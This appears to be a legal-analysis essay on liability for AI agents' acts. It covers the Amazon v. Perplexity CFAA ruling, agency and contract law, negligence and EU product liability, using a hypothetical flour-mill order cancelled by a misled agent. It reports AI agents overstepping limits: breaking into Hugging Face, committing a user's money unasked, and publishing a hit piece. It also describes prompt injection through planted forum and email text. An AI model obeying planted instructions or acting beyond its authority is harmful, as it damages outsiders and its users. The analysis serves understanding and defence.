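If an AI model running on someone else's computers sends a flour mill a cancellation from a bakery's account, a court could treat the cancellation as the act of the bakery owner or of the model's deployer. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit became the first American federal appeals court to consider a question of this kind, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. It decided that customers, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. The ruling covers only anti-hacking law, and the answer may differ for claims based on a contract or on harm to an outsider.

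### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how it works. When a customer who is logged in to Amazon asks for toilet paper, the browser fetches a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back the next instruction. The Assistant carries it out in the browser, and the browser fetches the next page. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

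Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store. Browsers normally send websites a user-agent string, a short label that identifies the software. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if this label had identified it, but Perplexity chose not to send one that did. In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of evading identification, putting customers' data at risk and making shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery.

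Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. On 9 March 2026 a trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of customers' accounts. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Amazon's refusal mattered and customers' permission could not replace Amazon's. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court suspended the order before it took effect.

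### Why the court chose the user

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit read that word to mean a person or an organisation and held that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle the case, because two parties can use the same tool. The judges observed that the Assistant "relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). Amazon argued that the server instructions made the Assistant's actions Perplexity's own. Perplexity compared the Assistant to the browser feature that fills in a customer's address.

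The court sided with Perplexity because of the meaning of "access", which the Supreme Court defined in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but only the customer's browser entered Amazon's system.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for private lawsuits. If Perplexity had accessed Amazon without authorisation, its customers might have committed a crime by helping, and the judges doubted that Congress wanted to criminalise shopping with an AI browser. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports their view that customers who got a worse shopping experience would blame the Assistant they had chosen to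 use.

### Power Ventures and the location of the software

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same court decided in 2016. Power let people see their accounts on several social networks in one place. With users' permission, it logged in to Facebook and caused messages to go out to their friends. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked it, but Power got around the block. The court held that Power had violated the CFAA, even though its users had given permission. It compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box but brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank can turn that person away despite the friend's permission.

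At the hearing in the Perplexity case, Judge Eric Tung also used the analogy of a key. According to Stockopedia, he suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, and said that much of the case depended on choosing the right analogy. The court ultimately distinguished *Power Ventures* because the judges in that case had mostly discussed authorisation and had assumed that Power gained access. It found a closer match in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 case about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant did more than collect data, but neither company's own servers contacted the website.

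The panel therefore did not decide that a customer's permission is enough. If Perplexity's servers had logged in to Amazon themselves, *Power Ventures* would have been a serious problem for Perplexity. Wilson Sonsini and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) both conclude that companies face less risk under the CFAA if the agent works through the user's device.

A test based on where the software runs makes some sense in a law against computer break-ins, where it matters who entered the system. It is a poor general test of responsibility, because a company could move its agent from a data centre to the customer's laptop without changing the request, the purchase or the effect on the shop.

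Copyright courts have faced the same problem, and internetcases compares the Perplexity ruling with two of their cases. In *Netcom*, an internet provider's system automatically copied what a user had posted, and the copying did not count as the provider's own act. In *Aereo*, the Supreme Court held that a company was itself showing television programmes to the public, although subscribers pressed the buttons. internetcases takes from *Aereo* the principle that an operator may be responsible if it built its system to produce the result the law is concerned with, but it considers the Perplexity ruling closer to *Netcom*. Under the *Aereo* principle, a deployer would find it harder to deny responsibility for the acts of an agent built to cancel orders than for those of a general-purpose browser.

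Eric Goldman thinks the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's access to Amazon invites courts to examine closely what an agent's provider does for its users, without a clear line for when the provider counts as the one who acted. Commenting on McCarthy's (2026) account in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, he recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG. As he understands the facts, RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets and sent their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. He wonders whether Amazon could still win against Perplexity on other legal grounds.

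### Tort claims and a second complaint

The court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It did not address whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, "including tort claims", and left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant enough to count as the one gaining entry. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the judges did not need to decide whether Amazon had refused authorisation or suffered enough loss. The mill's deployer could cite the ruling to argue that an agent is its user's tool, but the ruling does not prevent the mill from suing the deployer for careless design.

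The ruling also gives little guidance on agents that a company runs without an outside user. In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*, Mike Masnick discusses the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. A court could not have attributed the break-in to a customer, because there was none. Masnick thinks OpenAI could in principle face a CFAA claim over how it set up such a test, although the claimant would have to prove intent.

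Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel on 18 August (FindLaw, 2026), and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint of 21 September, in which Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can prove that those servers contacted Amazon's, the main reason for the August decision no longer holds.

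### What the user may owe the website

If the customer is the one who enters Amazon, Amazon can hold the customer to its conditions of use. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon remains free to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". Amazon has already begun to rely on those terms. On 20 September it started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. In a message quoted by Constantin, it told people who had sent Muse to shop there that an unauthorised agent breaks the conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

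Masnick worries that a website that wants to keep agents out now knows to pursue the people who use them. A threatening letter can frighten an ordinary person even if no lawsuit follows, and he suspects that the likely public backlash is the main thing holding Amazon back. He points out that the record industry spent years suing its own customers.

A site can win a contract claim even when its hacking claim fails. LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ under the CFAA because the profiles hiQ collected were public. LinkedIn later won a ruling that hiQ had broken its user agreement, and Ropes & Gray report that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. An individual shopper causes far less loss than a company that copies profiles in bulk, so a site would be more likely to close the shopper's account than to sue. For a small business that buys or sells through its account,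 closure could be worse than a lawsuit.

Goldman sees a conflict between protecting people who use agents and letting website owners control access. If every website can set contractual traps for agents, people risk liability unless they research the terms of every site their agent visits, and few would. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and website owners need to be able to keep hostile software out, though Goldman expects them to claim more control than they need.

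One way to protect users would be to presume that an agent has permission to do whatever its user could do on the site by hand. EFF's argument that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool lends some support to this presumption. The user already has a right to browse and buy, and sites don't usually ask whether someone uses a screen reader or a password manager. The presumption would spare users from checking terms they cannot realistically check, and would make the site explain what harm the agent does.

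A website can't easily tell a customer's agent from a thief's, or from a customer's agent that an attacker has hijacked. The presumption would therefore be easier to defend if it covered only agents that identify themselves, which Perplexity declined to do. But once agents identify themselves, a shop can block them merely for ignoring its advertising. A workable rule would probably have to require agents to identify themselves honestly and limit the reasons a site can refuse them. That rule would settle only whether an agent may use the site, and the agent could still order the wrong thing.

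### Borrowing from agency law

Agency law can attribute an agent's knowledge to its principal, and it also decides whose act it is when one person acts for another. Actual authority is what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want, based on express instructions and what they imply. Apparent authority is what an outsider reasonably believes the agent may do, if that belief comes from something the principal said or did. For example, a purchasing manager who has ordered a bakery's flour for years can usually bind the bakery, even if the owner has privately told the manager to stop.

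For accidents and other civil wrongs, an employer is vicariously liable for what employees do in the course of their work, even when they do it badly, but normally not for what they do entirely for their own purposes.

An AI agent falls outside the rules of agency law because software can't consent. The Restatement (Third) of Agency of 2006 calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, a malfunction has the same legal consequences for the user as the malfunction of any other instrument, even if neither the user nor the designer expected it. Agency law between people also relies on agents having money and owing their principals a duty of loyalty. Software cannot owe that duty, and because it has no money, an outsider cannot sue it for claiming authority it did not have, as they could sue a human agent.

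Courts may still borrow the concepts. Apparent authority transfers easily, because it depends only on what the principal did and what the outsider could reasonably believe. Actual authority is harder to transfer, because it depends on the agent's own understanding, so a court would probably have to ask how a sensible assistant would have read the same instruction. "Review our suppliers" might then cover drafting a cancellation for the owner to approve, but not sending one.

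Scope of employment is the element of vicarious liability that is hardest to apply to AI agents. An employee who sends a malicious email out of personal spite is acting outside that scope, but an AI agent has no private purposes, so there is no clear point at which it stops acting for its principal. The closest equivalent is an agent following an injected instruction, although it still uses the access its user gave it.

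### Contracts that software makes

Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, allows the parties' software, or "electronic agents," to form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person, for instance when someone orders from an automated shop.

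The statute's "electronic agent" is any program that can act or respond without human review, so a simple ordering script qualifies. Calling the program an "agent" does not make agency law apply. The drafters' commentary treats the program as a tool and holds whoever uses it responsible for the results. It also leaves courts to adapt the definition to programs that learn from experience. A shopper whose agent has paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs therefore probably has a valid contract, unless the shop had reason to notice that something had gone wrong or a special rule on electronic errors applies.

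The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, went further in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. The parties can agree in advance on how to decide who performed an automated action. If they haven't, the action is treated as the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose. The Model Law also offers a rule that the other side may not rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. This resembles the test in *Quoine*, where the buyers needed to show that B2C2 knew of their mistake.

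The surprise rule protects users only when the counterparty should have been suspicious. A shop should hesitate if an agent orders 4,000 eggs for a household. But if the agent orders two dozen when the user wanted one dozen, the shop has no reason to be suspicious, and the user will have to pay.

### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision from British Columbia, is an early example of a company paying for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it, and Air Canada refused the refund.

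The airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another, and awarded C$650.88 for the difference in fares, plus interest and fees.

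The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had relied on it. Although people often describe the case as one in which an airline had to keep its chatbot's promise, the tribunal did not need to find that the chatbot had authority to change the fare rules. The decision does not bind other courts, but it fits with the Hamm ruling on the cosmetic clinic, where the business that used a chatbot to talk to customers was also responsible for what it said. In the flour mill's case, the bakery is in that position.

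### Whether the cancellation binds the bakery

The mill never saw the owner's request for a review, only a cancellation from the bakery's ordering account. If the owner had let the agent place or change orders before, the mill has a strong argument that the agent had apparent authority. If this was the agent's first contact with the mill, the argument is weaker, but a business that hands over its ordering account generally takes the risk that someone will misuse it. Treating the agent as the bakery's tool leads to the same result more directly. The statutes on automated contracts also support that result, but they mainly concern making and performing contracts, so a court might have to extend them to a cancellation.

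The mill may not want the cancellation to count as the bakery's act, however. If it does count, and the supply contract lets the bakery cancel without giving a reason, the order is over and the bakery owes nothing. The mill would then do better to argue that the agent had no authority, which would leave the order in force. If the contract does not allow cancellation, the mill can treat the cancellation as a breach and claim its loss. That loss would normally be well below €40,000, since the mill can sell the flour to someone else.

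The wording of the message could also matter. If it said only that the bakery was cancelling, the mill had no reason to doubt it. But if it gave a criminal conviction of the mill's as the reason, the mill knew at once that somebody had made a mistake, because it had none. The owner could then argue that the mill should have telephoned before relying on the message.

An owner who spots the error quickly can try to withdraw the cancellation. English and American law generally let a buyer who has wrongly cancelled do this until the seller accepts the cancellation or acts on it, for example by selling the flour elsewhere.

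The emails to the two other bakeries are further from what the owner asked for. In the version with planted instructions, the attacker chose the message and the agent merely had access to the owner's account. A court that treated the agent strictly as a tool would still attribute the emails to the owner, which seems harsh on someone who asked for a list of suppliers. The result would be less harsh if the mill had to prove that the owner was careless in giving the agent such free use of the account.

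### Recovering the loss from the deployer

If the owner has to compensate the mill or pay more for replacement flour, the natural next step is a claim against the deployer, starting from their contract. Such contracts often include a warning that the agent makes mistakes, limit the deployer's liability to a small sum, and make the user responsible for whatever the agent does. Consumer law may override some of these terms, but the bakery is a business and has less protection. Even between businesses, English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable exclusion in standard terms, and the owner would have a fair argument that a clause excluding all responsibility for unrequested actions is unreasonable.

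The owner's best evidence would be a specific promise from the deployer. If the deployer had advertised a confirmation step before every cancellation and the agent skipped it, the owner could show that the product did not work as advertised. It would be much harder to prove that the agent should have distrusted a forum post, especially if the terms told users to check the agent's work.

The owner could also argue that the deployer itself is the agent in the legal sense. A company can consent, hold money and owe duties, and users do give it access to their accounts, much as Judge Tung's customer hands over the key. If so, the deployer would owe the owner care, loyalty and obedience to instructions, and the mill could sue it for acting without authority. The deployer would answer that it agreed only to supply software, and the Ninth Circuit's description of the Assistant as the user's tool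 would support that answer. But if the deployer calls its AI agent a tool, it must expect questions about whether it built the tool safely.

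## Negligence and product defects when content misleads an agent

If an AI agent is a tool, the flour mill can sue over how companies made and supplied the agent. The mill would have to show that a company was careless to succeed in negligence, or that the agent itself was unsafe to succeed under product liability.

To win a negligence claim in English or American law, the mill must prove that the company owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. The mill is most likely to fail on the last point.

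### A duty to a stranger

The mill's lack of a contract with the deployer or the developer does not by itself defeat its claim. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she fell ill because of a decomposed snail in a bottle of ginger beer that a friend had bought her. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer can owe a duty of care to the person who uses its product, even if someone else bought it. American courts had reached much the same position in 1916. An agent that can cancel orders and send emails will foreseeably affect the people and businesses it deals with.

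The deployer has a better argument in the second version of the case, where the forum post contains planted instructions. Courts don't normally make one person responsible for stopping another from doing wrong, and the deployer has never met the attacker. The mill would reply that it objects to what the deployer itself did, which was to give a program access to a bakery's email account while letting it read text from anyone on the internet. Courts are more willing to find a duty when the defendant created the danger that a wrongdoer exploited.

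### How much care is reasonable

American lawyers often explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is a breach if B < P × L.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 5,000 of an agent's cancellations rests on a false accusation and costs the supplier €10,000. The expected loss is €2 per cancellation. A confirmation step takes the user ten seconds, which costs about 8 cents at €30 an hour. Users will approve many of the bad cancellations anyway, but even if the step prevents only one in ten, it saves an average of 20 cents per cancellation, which is more than it costs. A confirmation step before every web page would probably cost more than it saves, because opening a page rarely harms anyone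 and the user would have to confirm so often.

Courts also look at what the industry does. The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking the user before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and giving an agent only the access it needs. It also discusses the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. The bakery's agent had all three. One proposed safeguard is never to let an agent have them all at once, although the Forum notes that such restrictions can make agents less useful.

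A company can follow industry practice and still be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios and heard the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. This reasoning partly answers Goldman's objection that the court in *Walters v. OpenAI* judged the company by a practice that the company largely sets.

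Even so, reasonable care will not stop every injection. The mill would have no negligence claim if an attack succeeded despite the companies' reasonable care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if care cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders.

### Five parties who might have been careless

The Frontier Model Forum divides the work of securing an agent among five groups. The table pairs each group's share with a possible complaint in the mill's case. "Memory poisoning" means corrupting what an agent saves between tasks.

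| Party | Share of the work | Possible complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anticipate how others will deploy the model; defend it against injection and memory poisoning | The model obeyed a forum post |
| Deployer | Isolate the agent, limit its access, check inputs and outputs, watch for odd behaviour | The agent could email strangers and cancel a €40,000 order unasked |
| Tool supplier | Provide tools that others build into agents | The email tool accepted any recipient |
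| Site | Possibly detect what an agent has authority to do | The ordering page took the cancellation without a check |
| User | Choose the agent's tasks and permissions | The owner gave it free use of the account |

The entry for sites could count against the mill. If the agent cancelled through the mill's own ordering page, the deployer could argue that the mill should have asked for confirmation of such a large cancellation. Many courts would reduce the mill's compensation if they agreed.

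The Forum's brief gives security advice and does not cover who pays when several parties fail at once. Many legal systems let a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the defendants who caused it, and that defendant can then claim shares from the others. An expert in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* compares this to a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product and the shop then pursuing the manufacturer.

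### Whether more care would have helped

The mill also has to show that it would have escaped the harm if the company had been careful. That is easy for the emails, because a confirmation step would probably have stopped them. But an owner who believed the agent's report would have approved cancelling the order, so for that harm the mill would do better to criticise the report. If the agent had written that the accusation came from one anonymous post, the owner might have telephoned the mill first.

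The company must have been able to foresee this general kind of harm, but it need not have foreseen every step that led to it. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses Anat Lior's argument that AI failures are foreseeable as a class even when nobody could have predicted the particular one. Yao accepts this as a reason to recognise a duty, but thinks it does little to divide the fault between several parties. The Independent Tribune reports that if AI agents break into other companies' systems more often, claimants will find it easier to argue that the next break-in was foreseeable. California makes a similar argument in its November 2026 suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Los Angeles Times.

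### When someone else intended the harm

In the version with planted instructions, the deployer will argue that the attacker's deliberate act caused the emails and broke the chain of causation between any carelessness and the harm. This defence often works when a stranger commits a crime that the defendant had no particular reason to expect.

Blaming someone else's act works badly as a defence when the defendant was supposed to guard against that act. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator who was alone in a client's house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief stole the client's jewellery, and the decorator had to pay for it. Section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts contains a similar rule for the United States, under which someone else's act, even a crime, is no excuse if its likelihood is what makes the defendant careless.

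*Smith v Littlewoods* (1987) had the opposite outcome. Vandals set fire to an empty cinema in Scotland, and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The neighbours lost their case against the cinema's owner, which had not known that people were getting in and lighting fires. The neighbours were strangers to the owner, as the mill is to the deployer, whereas the decorator had a contract with the householder.

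A deployer in 2026 can't plead that kind of ignorance. The Frontier Model Forum lists prompt injection among the main attacks on agents. Its example, which is close to the mill's case, is an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions that lead the agent to forward private messages to the attacker. Developers also know that contestants in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues misled every model they tried. The deployer can still argue that it took sensible precautions and that this attacker used a previously unseen technique, but that argument is about breach, and a court would have to examine the deployer's safeguards to decide it.

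In the version without planted instructions, the post's author may never have thought about AI agents. That does little to help the deployer, because false accusations are common on forums, and a company that sends an agent to read forums should expect it to find some.

### Purely financial loss

The mill could win on all these points and still recover nothing for its lost order. Courts in England and most American states generally do not compensate financial loss in negligence unless it follows from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on four more melts it could have completed during the power cut. The mill's flour is undamaged, and it has lost only a sale.

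Judges worry that such claims would never end. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". If a flour order is cancelled, a haulier might also lose a delivery and a farmer a sale. The California Supreme Court applied the rule in 2019 to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of the area. The worry is less convincing for the mill's own claim, since the agent named one company and cancelled its order.

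There are exceptions. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords allowed a man to sue his former employer over a careless reference that had kept him from getting work, but they had a relationship that the mill and the deployer lack. Section 824 of the German Civil Code is more promising. It makes people liable for asserting or spreading a false factual claim that endangers someone's credit or livelihood if they should have known it was false, even without damage to property.

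Defamation claims are also exempt from the rule on financial loss, but in American courts they are the claims Section 230 is most likely to block.

### Design defects

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a product has a defective design if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The claimant therefore usually has to describe a safer design. This test is close to negligence, but the evidence concerns the product more than its makers' behaviour. Courts in some states ask, instead or as well, whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, which is hard to judge for something as new as an AI agent.

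The mill could point to an alternative design in which the agent asks before it emails anyone new. The Frontier Model Forum describes a more ambitious alternative called CaMeL, which turns the user's request into code in a restricted programming language. It tracks where each piece of data came from as the code runs, so text from a forum can't become a command. An expert could plausibly testify that this design would have stopped the emails in the second version. The deployer would answer that strict controls make an agent less useful, and the court would have to weigh that loss against the added safety. CaMeL might not have saved the order, because the agent treated the accusation as data and still relied on it.

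American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had spent months talking to a chatbot. The May 2025 ruling was on motions to dismiss, so it did not decide that the chatbot was defective, although Tran (2026) writes in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* that the court resolved the question cleanly as a design defect. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model state bill from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, would classify the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, but it is not law. Classifying software as a product would not by itself let the mill recover its losses, because American product liability also generally excludes purely financial loss.

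### The EU Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 treats software as a product, including an AI system that runs in the cloud. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A company that sells an agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer, and the developer of the underlying model can be liable as a component manufacturer.

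A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, the product's ability to keep learning, and the foreseeable effect of other products that connect to it. An agent that obeys instructions on any web page might well fail this test. But people may not be entitled to expect an agent to resist every malicious instruction, because experts doubt that anyone can eliminate such attacks. Liability would therefore depend largely on whether the manufacturer had limited what a misled agent could do.

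Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they had sold the product. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software under their control, or from their failure to supply an update that the product needed to stay safe. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can change it at any time, so it remains responsible for weaknesses that attackers discover after launch.

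The directive also helps claimants with proof. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that they are likely. The company can rebut each presumption.

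Article 13 of the directive largely removes the argument that an attacker broke the chain of causation. If a defect contributed to the damage, the company's liability is not reduced because a third party also contributed. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity weakness. The directive covers the destruction of private data, so if planted text makes an agent delete a user's family photographs, the user could claim from the manufacturer without finding the attacker. If the user can restore the photographs from a free backup, there may be no loss to claim for.

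The mill cannot claim under these rules because only natural persons can. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. The bakery owner could not claim the extra cost of replacement flour, because that loss is purely financial.

The distinction between relaying and acting matters here too, because information by itself is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it meant minutes, and a reader had a bad reaction. The Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The manufacturer of an agent that only passes on a dangerous tip could try to rely on that ruling, but would have much more trouble doing so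 if the agent had acted on the tip.

The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have been more useful to the mill. It would have applied to claims based on fault, and covered any type of victim and any loss that national law compensates. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal later that year.

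### Yao's interaction-based framework

Yao proposes dividing fault between the user and the companies behind an agent, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people plan and act together. A court would find the harmful step in the agent's log and ask how it related to what the user wanted.

When the user controls every step, the agent is a pure tool and ordinary product law applies. If the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose careless methods are generally not the client's responsibility. A user who follows the agent's advice is like a professional relying on a consultant. If the agent pursues a goal nobody gave it, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", a departure from work so large that the employer is not liable. The developer would then be strictly liable for a defective design.

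Yao tests this on four cases. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao would look first to the companies if the system had no spending cap or approval step, but would hold Heyneman partly at fault if he had knowingly authorized the agent to commit his money. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Their share of the blame would depend on whether the system had made clear that the citations were unverified.

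In the third case, based on lawsuits against Character Technologies, a companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm, and Yao holds the developer alone responsible. In the fourth, a coding agent published a "hit piece" about a software maintainer after its code was turned down. The person running it had given it broad freedom and had not read the post before it was published. Yao would consider how much freedom that person knowingly gave, but might still put most of the blame on a company whose system allowed publication without review.

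Yao derives a "Reasonable Agent" standard of care from these cases. The agent must ask before any high-risk action, show its sources and its uncertainty, and periodically check that it is still pursuing the user's goal. The company must keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and a court could hold missing logs against whoever controlled them. Yao argues that judges can check for these features more easily than they can assess the quality of a model's output.

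None of the four cases involves planted content, so the mill's case is a useful extra test. The cancellation looks like an unauthorised means to an authorised review, so the agent counts as a contractor for that act. The emails are a frolic because they have no real connection with the review. The owner would probably not be liable for either, but the framework gives little guidance on how to share the loss with an attacker.

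The analogies also do not fully support Yao's conclusions. The victim of a careless human contractor can sue the contractor, but nobody can sue an AI agent, so Yao makes the developer or deployer pay instead. That may be sensible, but contractor law does not require it. Similarly, the frolic rule explains why the owner should not pay, but not why the developer should be strictly liable, especially for a financial loss that product liability usually excludes.

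Confirmation steps also have a practical weakness. Yao concedes that users may come to approve everything out of habit, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that some forms of human approval may create "the illusion of oversight". No one has yet compared the framework with actual court decisions. The standard of care is the more useful half of the proposal, because the mill could use it as a list of missing precautions without accepting any of the analogies.

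### Laws and proposals in the United States

California's AB 316, enacted in October 2025, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability merely by saying that the system acted autonomously. The Independent Tribune points out that a company can still deny that it caused the harm, or argue that someone else was partly to blame. The mill's deployer could therefore still blame the attacker.

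The White House's National Policy Framework, published on 20 March 2026, recommends shielding developers from liability under state law when other people use their models unlawfully. Congress has not enacted this recommendation, and it is unclear whether someone who plants text for other people's agents is "using" a model. Tran argues that a duty to design a product safely is hard to separate from liability for what other people do with it, and expects states to prefer narrow rules that are easy to defend. On that view, a law requiring agents to ask before emailing strangers would probably survive, while a law requiring companies to keep adapting their safeguards as attackers change their methods would be easier to challenge.

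In autumn 2026, politicians argued over whether lawsuits could replace new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules. Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". One advantage of this approach is that regulators don't have to predict every harm.

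Critics answer that existing law has gaps. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, and law professor Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human while "no one could be liable under current law". The mill's cancelled order is a more ordinary example of a loss that may not be recoverable in a lawsuit.

Several members of Congress want to change liability law. Senator Josh Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Stanciuc adds that developers would be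 liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which is a fault rule. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further, making developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care.

Two Senate drafts would instead create a duty of care. Barnes & Thornburg describe one from March that would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. The other would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

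The liability rule closest to the mill's problem is in the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the bill would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Both the cancellation and the emails seem to fit that description, though the mill would need the final text to cover financial loss. None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed.

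## Who should correct an agent's errors, and how quickly

Even if the flour mill wins in court, the money will probably arrive years after the lost order. In the first few days, the mill needs someone to reinstate the order and tell the two other bakeries that the story is false. The law could impose a correction duty, a duty to stop, repair and report an error after learning of it. The duty need not depend on fault, because a company that took every reasonable precaution may still be the only one able to fix the mistake.

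### Five tasks

Fully correcting an error involves no longer repeating it, removing it from caches and saved memory, telling the people who received it, undoing the act where possible, and preventing a recurrence.

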